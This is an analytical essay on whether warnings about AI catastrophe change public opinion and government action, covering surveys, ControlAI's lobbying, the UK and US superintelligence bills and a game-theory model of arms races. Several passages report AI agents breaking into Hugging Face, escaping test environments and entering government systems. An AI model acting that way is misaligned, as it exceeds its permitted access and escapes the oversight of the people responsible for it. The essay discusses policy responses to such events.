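Warnings can have larger effects when people read more. Between January and May 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave a group of Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. They mainly studied whether it matters if writers describe AI in human terms, and included this group to check that reading could change people's views at all. They analysed the answers of 97 people who had passed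 a reading test. After reading the excerpts, these people thought AI was worse for society and were less confident that testing could make it safe.

The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real change with how well they fit no change. The data fit a change about 147,000 times better for AI's effect on society and about 37 times better for safety testing. The result for loss of human control was inconclusive. The questions about testing and control differed before and after reading, so those two results are less certain. The clearest effect of reading about catastrophe was a lower opinion of AI in general. The mood of the articles may have influenced people more than the argument did. Less faith in safety testing could also be a drawback for campaigners who want governments to require it.

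Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran much larger experiments, with 10,800 participants in all. People saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or praised its benefits. All groups were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, the catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms. This weakens Weiss-Blatt's complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from other risks. Such talk may still distract journalists and legislators, whom the experiments did not test.

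The results of a pilot study by Noah Wilson, who advocates this kind of outreach, look far more encouraging than those of AI Impacts. After reading a three-minute article on superintelligence, 52 per cent of participants were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56 per cent were more supportive of federal regulation.

Even a message that makes a danger feel close may not change what people want done about it. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, tested this on two subjects other than AI risk. Some participants spent several minutes writing a story, with an AI system's help, about how their own lives would go if cuts to science funding delayed their medical care, or if hackers disabled satellites. Others read an expert's story on the same subject, and a third group wrote about something unrelated. Compared with the expert's story, the personal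 one made both dangers feel closer by nearly the same amount, a little under 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Support for satellite security rose by 0.54 standard deviations, but support for science funding rose by only 0.16. People who knew little about science funding changed their views more than those who knew a lot, as the newcomers did at Harvard.

Researchers at Harvard, AI Impacts and Hou's group all took their final measurement in the same sitting as the message. Their results show that opinions can shift for an hour or so. Campaigners who need support to last through an election or a long treaty negotiation have no comparable evidence that it will.

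The July 2026 attack let Engagious roughly compare how well a real event and an expert's warning persuade people. In the first round, Engagious told people to worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not, and the catastrophic part of the message seemed implausible. For the second round, Engagious replaced the appeal to the three executives with a plain account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and people took the future dangers much more seriously. Engagious had also changed other parts of the script, and focus groups are too small to measure the size of an effect. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that people need an example before they can imagine something they have never seen, and it suggests that a warning shot works only if somebody explains it.

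### How high voters rank it

In a Seismic Foundation survey conducted before the latest incidents, *On the Razor's Edge* (Trippenbach et al., 2025), people in the United States and Europe ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. They also tended to think an AI catastrophe was unlikely. So people can sincerely agree that AI *could* threaten humanity without intending to do anything about it.

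By the American elections of November 2026, AI had become a more visible issue, but polls differed on how much it mattered to voters. In an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults in October, 35 per cent counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, far behind the economy at 85 per cent, the cost of living at 84, health care at 69 and the war with Iran at 64 (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). Gallup found that 30 per cent of registered voters considered the building of data centres extremely important. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports from exit polls that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. But the Republican pollster Cygnal found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*,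 2026).

These results are compatible. A voter can call five issues important and still base their vote on one, which for nearly everybody was not AI. The figures of 30 per cent and more than half were also specifically about data centres, which people dislike for many reasons. None of the four results measures how many people voted out of fear of extinction, but by Cygnal's figure it can't have been more than about one in a hundred.

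Yet opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters passed 27 measures against data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. People voting on a single data centre don't have to weigh AI against the price of groceries, so a concern that comes last in a congressional race can decide the vote when it is the only issue. This may be the most useful result of the election for campaigners who can't make AI a leading national issue.

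But this is weak evidence that their main message persuades people, because voters objected to data centres over electricity bills, water and the environment. In Cygnal's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" buildings where hardly anyone works, and some wondered whether the buildings would be used to spy on them. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, thought voters were angrier about a world that seemed to be slipping out of their control than about any particular thing AI had done.

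### Saying it and believing it

The commenter who set out the competence objection suspected that most people who hear about AI risk change only what they profess to believe. The gap between polls and votes seems to support this strongly. In September, 17 per cent of adults said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and in November, 1 per cent of voters chose AI as the issue that drove their vote. The comparison is loose because the samples were different, but even if everyone in that 1 per cent expected AI to destroy humanity, most people who expected the same must have voted on something else. People who truly believed that they and their children were almost certain to die would surely care more about AI than that.

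Still, they may have seen nothing useful to do. The man in the commenter's example, who didn't move his furniture upstairs before a flood, may have had no upstairs. Theusch thought he had no way to control AI. In the September AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent of adults trusted neither party to handle it well. A frightened voter could sensibly vote on the cost of living if neither candidate had anything to offer on superintelligence. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to offer worried people something easy to do that would clearly help, and see whether they did it.

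There is less doubt that people's understanding is shallow. When Engagious described the Hugging Face attack, people brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Such stories can give someone the correct sense that machines might escape control, but they don't explain how training could give a system aims that its makers never intended. Rethink Priorities found that, among people who disagreed with the statement on extinction, about 9 per cent thought AI would stay under our control and 5 per cent thought it could do no harm because it was not conscious, sophisticated or independent enough. Someone with a well-founded fear should be able to answer these objections, but no pollster seems to have asked the 59 per cent who agreed with the statement whether they could.

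So the commenter's suspicion is partly right. Most Americans will say that AI threatens humanity, but few rank it near the top of their concerns, and there is little sign that many could explain the danger. It is still unclear whether they sincerely believe it, because almost nobody has tested whether they would act on that belief if it meant giving something up.

This is a weaker reason to avoid mass persuasion than it may seem. People who only profess a belief won't found an AI company or start a crash programme because of it, but they may well support sensible rules. In Engagious's first round, people favoured all six policies described to them, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The policies included government testing, compulsory incident reports and a switch to turn off AI in a crisis. Some of the conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if America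 did, but most of those men wanted a binding international agreement. In a Quinnipiac University poll that September, 86 per cent of adults supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

Campaigners for rules like these may not need to convince anyone that AI could cause extinction. MIRI does, because it wants a worldwide shutdown, and people would have to give up much more for that than for a testing requirement. Polls that measure only approval can't show how much people would give up.

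## Do persuaded officials act? Results in Britain and the United States

It is easier to tell what lawmakers will do about AI risk than what poll respondents will do, because lawmakers sign statements, speak in debates, propose bills and vote in public. These acts differ greatly in how much they demand of the lawmaker and how much they change. Signing a statement takes a minute and obliges no company to do anything. A speech puts the lawmaker's view on the record, and a bill turns that view into exact rules that opponents can attack. A government that adopts the bill has to give it time and put its own reputation at risk. AI companies don't have to follow the rules until they become law. One British campaign has gone through several of these stages in two years.

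### From a cold email to a signature

The nonprofit ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, and calls its method the Direct Institutional Plan. Its staff write the policies they want, including a complete draft law. They then try to meet everyone involved in making laws, explain the danger of extinction plainly, and ask each person to take a public position. They approach legislators, civil servants and journalists, and return repeatedly. The founder, Andrea Miotti, writing as Andrea (2026), argued that governments will not make the sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence unless their officials are deeply convinced of the danger. He expects that once enough countries fear superintelligence as much as nuclear war, they will ban it at home, inspect one another and sanction states that refuse.

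By March 2026 ControlAI, with fewer than 15 staff, had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 congressional offices in Washington. It started in Britain, where more than 110 lawmakers supported its campaign, and it uses Britain as its model for the other countries.

García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes the meetings she and her colleagues at ControlAI held between late 2024 and May 2025. About a third of the lawmakers were MPs, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. She first looked for politicians already interested in AI, but this was slow. Cold emails worked better than she had expected, as long as she kept following up. More than four in five of the people she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from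 using ChatGPT for small tasks. One staffer told her it was "only good for chicken recipes". An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom deal with constituents' problems, so hardly anyone in the office had time to study AI. Many lawmakers were glad to have 45 minutes to ask basic questions.

García Martínez opens by showing lawmakers the one-sentence statement of 2023 and the names under it, rather than asserting herself that AI could kill everyone, since a stranger from a campaign group has little authority to say so. She then explains what worries the signatories, beginning with the fact that engineers do not write an AI system's behaviour line by line. When some lawmakers suspect that company heads are only advertising their products, she replies that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees were willing to forfeit millions of dollars to do the same. She compares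 AI with bridges and medicines, which companies must show to be safe before anyone uses them, and brings polls and press cuttings to show that voters care. She keeps the argument short because politicians will not want to defend it if they cannot repeat it to constituents.

She also learned to look for unspoken assumptions. One parliamentarian was confident that if a company built something too dangerous, its board would stop it. She suggests asking someone who assumes this whether boards always work perfectly.

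Politicians are polite to almost everyone, so García Martínez judged the meetings by what the politicians did afterwards. One in three signed ControlAI's statement, although advisers had told her at the start that no lawmaker would support such strong wording. By early 2026, ControlAI put the figure at about one in two. The increase may be due to practice, the growing list of colleagues who had signed, or growing news coverage of AI.

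Lawmakers who sign ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, but not for a ban or a pause. The statement's first sentence reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, and a lawmaker can accept that they said this without agreeing. The second praises specialised AI, such as systems for science and medicine. In the third, signatories themselves say that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The last calls on Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation, so a Labour MP could sign simply to hold a Labour government to its word. The signatures therefore show that many politicians will publicly associate themselves with the fear of extinction, but not how many would vote to prohibit superintelligence.

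ControlAI's method partly answers the competence objection. A busy MP who trusts a list of eminent names learns that there is a danger, but not which law would reduce it. ControlAI gives him a draft, so he does not have to work that out. That he could not have written it himself matters less if the draft is good, but he probably won't notice if it is bad.

### Fast recruitment, compared with what?

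In an evaluation on the EA Forum, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI's recruitment in Britain with eight other campaigns. They chose the eight for variety, and most concerned the climate or the environment. They compared the number of supporters each campaign gained, the time it took and the size of its staff, and concluded that ControlAI deserved more funding. Both evaluators belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that works with ControlAI. They disclosed this conflict of interest, let ControlAI comment on a draft, and published the evaluation partly to invite criticism.

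They found that ControlAI had recruited 125 parliamentarians in the 16 months to 5 May 2026, with about three full-time staff working on the British parliaments. They called this among the fastest and most resource-efficient campaigns in recent British politics, but the results in their own table are more mixed. Of the 125 supporters, 32 sit in devolved legislatures and have no vote at Westminster. ControlAI recruited the other 93 at a rate of about 70 a year, compared with about 45 a year for Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill. But only about half of the 93 are MPs, so ControlAI gained roughly 35 MPs a year, while the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on membership of the European Union, gained 87 MPs in about twelve months.

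ControlAI does not clearly stand out in supporters per staff member either. It had about 23 Westminster supporters for each year of work by one parliamentary staff member, compared with 22 to 45 for Zero Hour and 17 to 29 for the People's Pledge. These figures are rough, partly because Zero Hour relied on pressure from constituents as well as on its staff.

The stronger argument for ControlAI is that it had a harder start than the People's Pledge. It had no contacts in Parliament, and only one serving legislator in the world, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI. The People's Pledge had well-connected organisers, Boris Johnson signed within ten days, and 61 per cent of the public already wanted a referendum. But a new subject has fewer organised opponents, so an MP risks less by signing.

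The evaluation also allows a rough comparison between meeting lawmakers and mobilising the public. About 48.5 per cent of the politicians who did not yet support the campaign began supporting it after a meeting. If that rate held across all 160 or so meetings, they produced just under 80 signatures, and more than 40 people signed without needing a meeting to persuade them. ControlAI's British subscribers sent lawmakers over 10,000 emails, which it estimates led directly to 5 to 10 signatures. Each signature therefore took about two meetings or at least a thousand emails. But the emails cost ControlAI very little, and they may have helped some lawmakers take the meetings seriously.

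One comparison favours mass campaigning. In May 2005 Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask, a campaign for a law to limit greenhouse gas emissions. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion in support. The government put a climate bill in its programme 18 months after the launch, and Parliament passed it in 2008. Two years after ControlAI's first emails, the government has not proposed a law on frontier AI. The Big Ask had far more staff, and most people already accepted that the climate was changing, so the comparison does not prove that letters work better than briefings. But of the nine campaigns, only the Big Ask ended in the kind of law ControlAI wants, a binding national law on a subject where no country had legislated before.

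Campaigns can also lose supporters in elections. The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI's list is less exposed to one party's defeat because it includes politicians from several parties and many members of the Lords, who do not stand for election.

None of these figures measures AI risk. For a signature to lower the risk, the lawmaker has to press for a law, Parliament has to pass it, the law has to restrain the companies that might build superintelligence, and the work must not move somewhere less careful as a result. lgonza and the co-author accept that it isn't yet clear whether the support will turn into policy, but they call ControlAI one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. Justifying that claim would require an estimate of how much each supporter lowers the risk.

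### Debates, an amendment and a bill

Some of ControlAI's signatories have also raised superintelligence in Parliament. The House of Lords debated it twice in January 2026. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened the second debate by asking what the government planned to do about an international moratorium, and he thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In the first, Lord Fairfax urged ministers to say publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to prevent its development in Britain and to seek an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). It is hard to tell whether ControlAI persuaded him or recruited someone already interested, because he said he had first spoken on the subject in the Lords in his twenties and had been interested in it ever since reading a book by an Oxford astrophysicist.

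In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel and ControlAI drafted an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill to protect essential services from attack. The amendment would allow a minister to order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, for instance if large parts of the country's infrastructure were likely to fail. Eleven Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs co-sponsored it. It could also put the first definition of superintelligence into law, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The Commons had not considered the amendment by May, and at the end of November the government was still promising to pass the bill.

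Sobel went further on 8 September, when he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted in full. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would make developing superintelligence a crime punishable by fines or prison, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. It covers systems that could seriously damage national security because they can evade or disable the authorities. The purposes listed in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* include monitoring and restricting earlier steps towards superintelligence as well as the finished system. That matters because a law that applied only to the finished system would come too late.

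The bill is unlikely to pass because it is a private member's bill, introduced by an MP rather than the government, and Parliament seldom finds time for such bills. MPs often use them to draw attention to a subject, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Sobel's bill did at least make the government take a position. On the day Sobel presented it, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers did not think a ban was the "right approach" but were exploring narrower measures on national security.

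So the campaign moved quickly through the stages that individual lawmakers control and slowed when it needed ministers to act. The evaluation suggests this was partly because ControlAI had little access to ministers. Between October 2024 and December 2025, the AI industry and its allies had at least 530 recorded meetings with British ministers about AI, while ControlAI had about one. At the science department, Google and DeepMind had 37, compared with 28 for all participants from outside the industry. The figures don't show what the companies asked for, and ministers have good reasons to meet them. ControlAI had also briefed the Prime Minister's office and given it a draft bill, but most of ControlAI's meetings were with people who could not put a bill into the government's programme.

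### What the British government has done

Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful AI systems before ControlAI began recruiting supporters for such rules. In September 2025, a parliamentarian complained in PoliticsHome that the science department had not even started the consultation its minister had called imminent more than a year earlier. When peers asked about AI legislation on 16 July 2026, a minister mentioned a bill to make regulation better for economic growth, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

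The government has since become much more worried, though it has moved slowly on legislation. Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in the cabinet. In early October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover. Four days later, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). The measures in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) were more tentative. The government would explore whether the cyber security bill and related rules could protect hospitals and other essential services from AI systems that evade human oversight, and how companies might report near misses.

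On 18 November a committee of MPs asked for much more. Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that the committee wanted a law in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator that could pause dangerous training runs, delay or forbid the release of a system, and require independent checks of companies' safety claims. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, currently depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The proposed regulator would have something like the off-switch that MIRI requested, at least within Britain, but a select committee can only make recommendations.

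On 30 November, Burnham warned another committee that AI systems might soon improve themselves without human direction and that the world was at a tipping point. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists what he planned to do: chair a cabinet committee on AI, offer other countries the AI Security Institute's help, and use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. The list does not include a law on frontier AI.

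The British prime minister now says publicly much of what ControlAI's staff had been telling backbenchers in private. But little has changed so far for AI companies, which still decide whether to let the institute test their models and can train whatever they like. Even a strict British law would have limited direct effect, because most of the leading companies are American or Chinese, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Any large reduction in risk would probably require the international agreement, which Burnham hopes to sign in November 2027.

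### Bills and laws in the United States

American officials began to favour regulation before ControlAI existed. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, towns and townships in 2022 and 504 in 2023. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent overall, from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans, and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 per cent.

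ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Hatz and colleagues think this is the most likely cause of the change, but they can't rule out others, and the open letter calling for a six-month halt appeared in the same period. The officials mostly had familiar harms in mind, such as surveillance and misinformation, so their answers are not evidence that they feared extinction. Officials may also want to regulate AI well before they know how. Of those surveyed, 52 per cent said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI, compared with 30 per cent who would. García Martínez found something similar in Britain.

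The most ambitious proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, announced on 23 September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need the department's approval before releasing an advanced system. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could dissolve companies that broke it. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher in OpenAI's safety group.

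This bill is much closer to the concerns of AI safety advocates than the data centre moratorium Sanders proposed in March. Unlike the moratorium, it would create an agency to decide what counts as safe and make an international ban the aim of American policy. According to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, it would also immediately halt dangerous abilities such as AI developing new AI without humans. In six months Sanders moved from a broad grievance about the industry to a detailed proposal about superintelligence, which is some evidence that a politician who is worried about AI can learn more about its risks.

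The definition of superintelligence in Sanders's bill is still a serious problem, because on a loose reading it might cover systems that companies already sell. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* quotes a summary that defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Sobel's bill avoids this problem by defining superintelligence by its ability to escape the authorities, but a regulator would have to judge that ability before anyone had seen the system use it.

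The bill had little chance of passing when Sanders and Casar announced it, because President Trump opposed such controls and his party held Congress. Bills that haven't passed also lapse when a Congress ends in January, and their sponsors then have to reintroduce them.

More modest proposals have had support from both parties. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that in June two House members, one from each party, released a draft that would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. In exchange, it would bar states from making or enforcing laws on the development of AI models for three years. A safety advocate might reasonably oppose that bargain if the states were likely to pass stricter rules. In July members of both parties introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee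 published her own plan for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The Trump administration has preferred voluntary measures. In June Trump signed an order under which companies may choose to show the government their frontier models before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

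States have been more willing to pass binding laws. They considered 191 AI bills in 2023 and enacted 14, on matters such as police use of AI, privacy and deepfakes in political advertising. California went further in September 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Its passage supports the view of Soares's friend that SB 1047 was slightly too controversial more than Soares's view that it was too timid. Soares could answer that the new law won't prevent extinction, and that it passed because it required less of developers.

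Money has so far given the industry an advantage in these disputes. The political network Leading the Future had $75 million, while ControlAI had little more than one full-time person working on Congress. In nine months ControlAI met 18 members and the staff of over 90 offices. Even so, the industry lost local votes on data centres in November. Those results are more binding than anything ControlAI has achieved in Washington, but fear of extinction had little to do with them.

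### How much of this was persuasion?

ControlAI can fairly claim credit for the British statement, the amendment and Sobel's bill, because its staff wrote or helped to write all three. Almost no legislator had signed anything similar before. By early May, 125 had signed the statement, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the attack can't explain those signatures. Some signatories, like Lord Fairfax, may have needed little persuading, but they would have had no statement to sign without the campaign.

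The cause of the government's change of tone is harder to identify. For a year and a half, ControlAI briefed parliamentarians and the Prime Minister's office without getting a government bill. Then, within a few months, Britain got a new prime minister, AI agents broke into several organisations, employees resigned in protest and company heads asked for slower progress. Any of these could have influenced ministers. Officials themselves cite recent events and people inside the field. Narayan referred to "extraordinary predictions from both companies and employees". Burnham relied on a briefing from the AI Security Institute and on conversations with the heads of AI companies, and he had spoken to Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before his warning. A cyberattack had also just disrupted the welfare department, and he believed AI tools had made it possible.

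The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) is further evidence that events mattered. In it, MPs wrote that AI agents had broken out of test environments and entered government systems, and that this had damaged public trust. The committee asked for a regulator with the power to halt training, though only one of its eleven members, Chris Bloore, appears on ControlAI's list of supporters. The other ten may have attended briefings without signing.

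American politicians gave similar reasons. Sanders's office cited the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to justify his bill, and ten House members from both parties pointed to escaped agents when they asked their leaders to speed up AI legislation. These statements explain why the politicians thought September was the right time, but not necessarily why they cared about AI risk. Sanders had spoken at length about extinction in March, before any of those incidents became public.

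Campaigning and events may also depend on each other to have an effect. Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that he had joined ControlAI's coalition and described the situation as "an early warning shot". He had tabled his shutdown amendment four months before the attack, so when ministers looked for ways to deal with AI systems that escape control, a proposal was already attached to one of their own bills. In October they said they would explore that bill. This would be expected if ControlAI had influenced where they looked, but a bill about attacks on essential services was an obvious place to look anyway.

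The effects of earlier persuasion are even harder to separate from those of the events of 2026. Britain founded its institute in 2023, the year of the open letters and the Bletchley summit, and three years later the institute's staff gave Burnham the warning he repeated. Amodei, whom Burnham consulted, had feared AI since at least 2016. If earlier advocates helped create the institute and alarm the people who run AI companies, their outreach caused part of what looks like the effect of events or company lobbying. The same history also includes the founding of companies that sped up AI development.

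### What the supporters want as well

Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, leads ControlAI's campaign to have Britain recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. In July she told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that companies were racing towards something they admitted could threaten humanity. She also complained that Britain was "being left behind when it comes to AI development" and relied completely on American and Chinese models. Success for her would mean guardrails, formal recognition of the threat, and "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI.

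These aims conflict if Britain uses the money to try to catch up with the companies Berger fears, but they are compatible if it goes to specialised systems for medicine or science, which ControlAI's statement endorses. Berger has made AI risk a priority and acted on it, but she still wants Britain to have more powerful AI than it has now.

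## Does alarm in government lead to restraint or to a race?

Berger wants both protection from superintelligence and more investment in British AI. Pursuing both does little harm in Britain, which is far behind, but the United States or China could build superintelligence first. An American president who took superintelligence seriously might halt most frontier development or spend public money to speed it up. People who oppose warning governments about AI risk fear that the president would speed it up.

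One LessWrong user who wrote about AI arms races first asked people in two private conversations whether to publish. They mostly thought that discussing the subject on the forum would do more good than harm. The user was less sure about spreading the idea to governments, because it might lead them to curb reckless development or might start an arms race. The user wanted careful agreement before anyone tried.

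### A government that is half awake

In 2025 a writer on the EA Forum argued that the outcome depends on how aware the American government is of AI's potential. While officials hardly think about superintelligence, ordinary politics can still slow AI down a little. Once they fully understand it, they will take the strongest measures to prevent a catastrophe. The danger is greatest shortly before that, when officials see that superintelligence could give one country decisive power over all the others but do not yet see AI itself as the threat, so they race to build it. The writer called this dip in safety the "valley of doom".

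The dip is due to securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. The measures depend on what people think the threat is. Officials who believe that AI threatens humanity have a reason to stop building it, but those who believe that China threatens their country and would win by using AI have a reason to build faster and override anyone who objects. The writer cited Nathan Sears's case studies of how governments had dealt with dangers to all of humanity. Once officials thought in terms of national security, they tended to act against a rival country and neglect the danger itself.

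In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner accepts that superintelligence could be catastrophic, yet he wants the United States to drastically accelerate AI development to stay ahead of China. He had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, so his case shows that someone can know the arguments about AI risk well and still favour a race.

The writer saw three ways in which governments might still slow AI down. One is that politicians respond to public worries about jobs, children, deepfakes and fraud with rules that burden AI companies, even if nobody fears superintelligence. This can work only while securitisation is weak, because governments that feel threatened often override strong domestic objections, as they did over civil liberties in the war on terror. The rules may also cover only released products, leaving companies free to build more powerful systems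 for their own use.

Fear of extinction could also slow AI directly. The writer says a little of this fear was enough for Britain to found its AI Security Institute. A treaty with China would need far more, because the fear would have to outweigh the demands of national security. A warning shot might produce that much fear, or a president might become frightened without one.

Finally, officials might conclude that national security requires them to stop. In *The Manhattan Trap*, the writer and Corin Katzke argued that superintelligence would threaten American security even if the American government built it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on deterrence. If states are ready to sabotage any rival project that comes close to superintelligence, nobody gains by trying to build it. The writer considered deterrence fragile. Spies might fail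 to find a project, a country could put its data centres under a mountain or under the sea, and China might not risk a war to attack them. An official who accepts that superintelligence would be decisive, but doubts deterrence on any of these grounds, still has a strong reason to race.

If the valley exists, whether to alarm a government depends on the chance of getting it all the way across and on how safe things would be if it stayed asleep. The writer could estimate neither, and admitted that the concept of being "awake" was confused. It combines knowing that superintelligence is possible, giving it high priority, expecting it to bring decisive power, and seeing something about it as a threat to survival. Officials may acquire these beliefs at different times and in a different order. An official who learned of the danger first might never want to race. The valley is therefore a prediction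 about which belief comes first, and it depends on the claim, familiar from the competence objection, that importance is easier to grasp than danger.

### A game about building and abstaining

Grace described a simple game in which these two beliefs can be separated. She wanted to show that countries developing AI are not necessarily in an arms race.

In an ordinary arms race, two sides each decide whether to build. A side loses 1 unit by building, and takes 10 from the other if it builds alone. Each side should build regardless of what the other does, because it gains 9 if the other doesn't build, and loses 1 instead of 10 if the other does. Grace then supposed that anything built would certainly destroy both sides, and that each would lose 10 as a result. In that case neither side should build, even if the other does, because building would only add 1 to its losses.

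She then considered a case in which, if either or both sides build, there is a 50 per cent chance of the disaster. If there is no disaster, the arms race ends as before. A lone builder loses 1 by building and is then equally likely to lose 10 or gain 10, so its expected payoff is −1. If both sides build, each loses 1 and has a 50 per cent chance of losing another 10, so each has an expected payoff of −6. A side that abstains while the other builds loses 10 whether the disaster happens or its rival wins.

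| One side's expected result | The other abstains | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| It builds | −1 | −6 |
| It abstains | 0 | −10 |

Each government does best by copying the other. If they trust each other, both can stay out of the race. Otherwise, both will race and end up worse off than if they had stayed out.

Grace worked out only the 50 per cent case. She added that the game would become an ordinary arms race if the chance of disaster were very low, and that nobody should build if it were very high. She did not calculate where the changes occur, so the figures from here on are not hers, though they follow from her payoffs. If *p* is the probability of disaster, a lone builder expects

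−1 − 10*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 9 − 20*p*,

which is above zero only if *p* is below 0.45. A side that builds when its rival builds expects −1 − 10*p*, which is better than −10 only if *p* is below 0.9. So below 45 per cent, building always pays. Above 90 per cent, it never does. In between, each side should copy the other.

Persuading a government that AI is dangerous raises its estimate of *p*. Persuading it that AI is important raises the prize it expects. Suppose a lone builder who survives gains 30 instead of 10, and all the other values stay the same. It now expects

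−1 − 10*p* + 30(1 − *p*) = 29 − 40*p*,

so building against a rival who abstains pays up to a 72.5 per cent chance of disaster. A government that put the chance at 60 per cent would have held back for the smaller prize but would go ahead for the larger one, even if its rival had already stopped.

The valley appears in these numbers too. A government that sees no prize has no reason to pay for building. If it comes to believe that the prize is worth 30 and the chance of disaster is 10 per cent, it expects to gain 25 by building alone. If it later decides that the chance of disaster is 80 per cent, it expects to lose 3 by building alone and would rather nobody built.

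Campaigners can also increase how much a government fears it would lose by staying out of the race. Vance worried that Americans might be enslaved to AI that China controlled. If a side that stays out would lose 30 instead of 10 when its rival builds and survives, then matching a rival that builds is the better choice until the chance of disaster reaches about 97 per cent. Warnings about China can therefore make it almost impossible to frighten a government out of a race that it believes its rival has joined.

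Between the two thresholds, a government's best choice depends largely on how likely it thinks its rival is to build. With Grace's original payoffs and a 50 per cent chance of disaster, it should build if it thinks that likelihood is more than 20 per cent. If the chance of disaster is 80 per cent, that threshold rises to 87.5 per cent. So a warning can help even if it doesn't convince a government that disaster is nearly certain, because a government that is more worried about disaster has reason to hold back even when it distrusts its rival.

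A warning that only one government believes may achieve nothing. Suppose Washington puts the chance of disaster from advanced AI at 70 per cent and Beijing puts it at 30 per cent. Beijing will build it regardless of what Washington does, and Washington, if it knows this, should build it too. Campaigners who brief only Western lawmakers might face this problem even if they persuade them.

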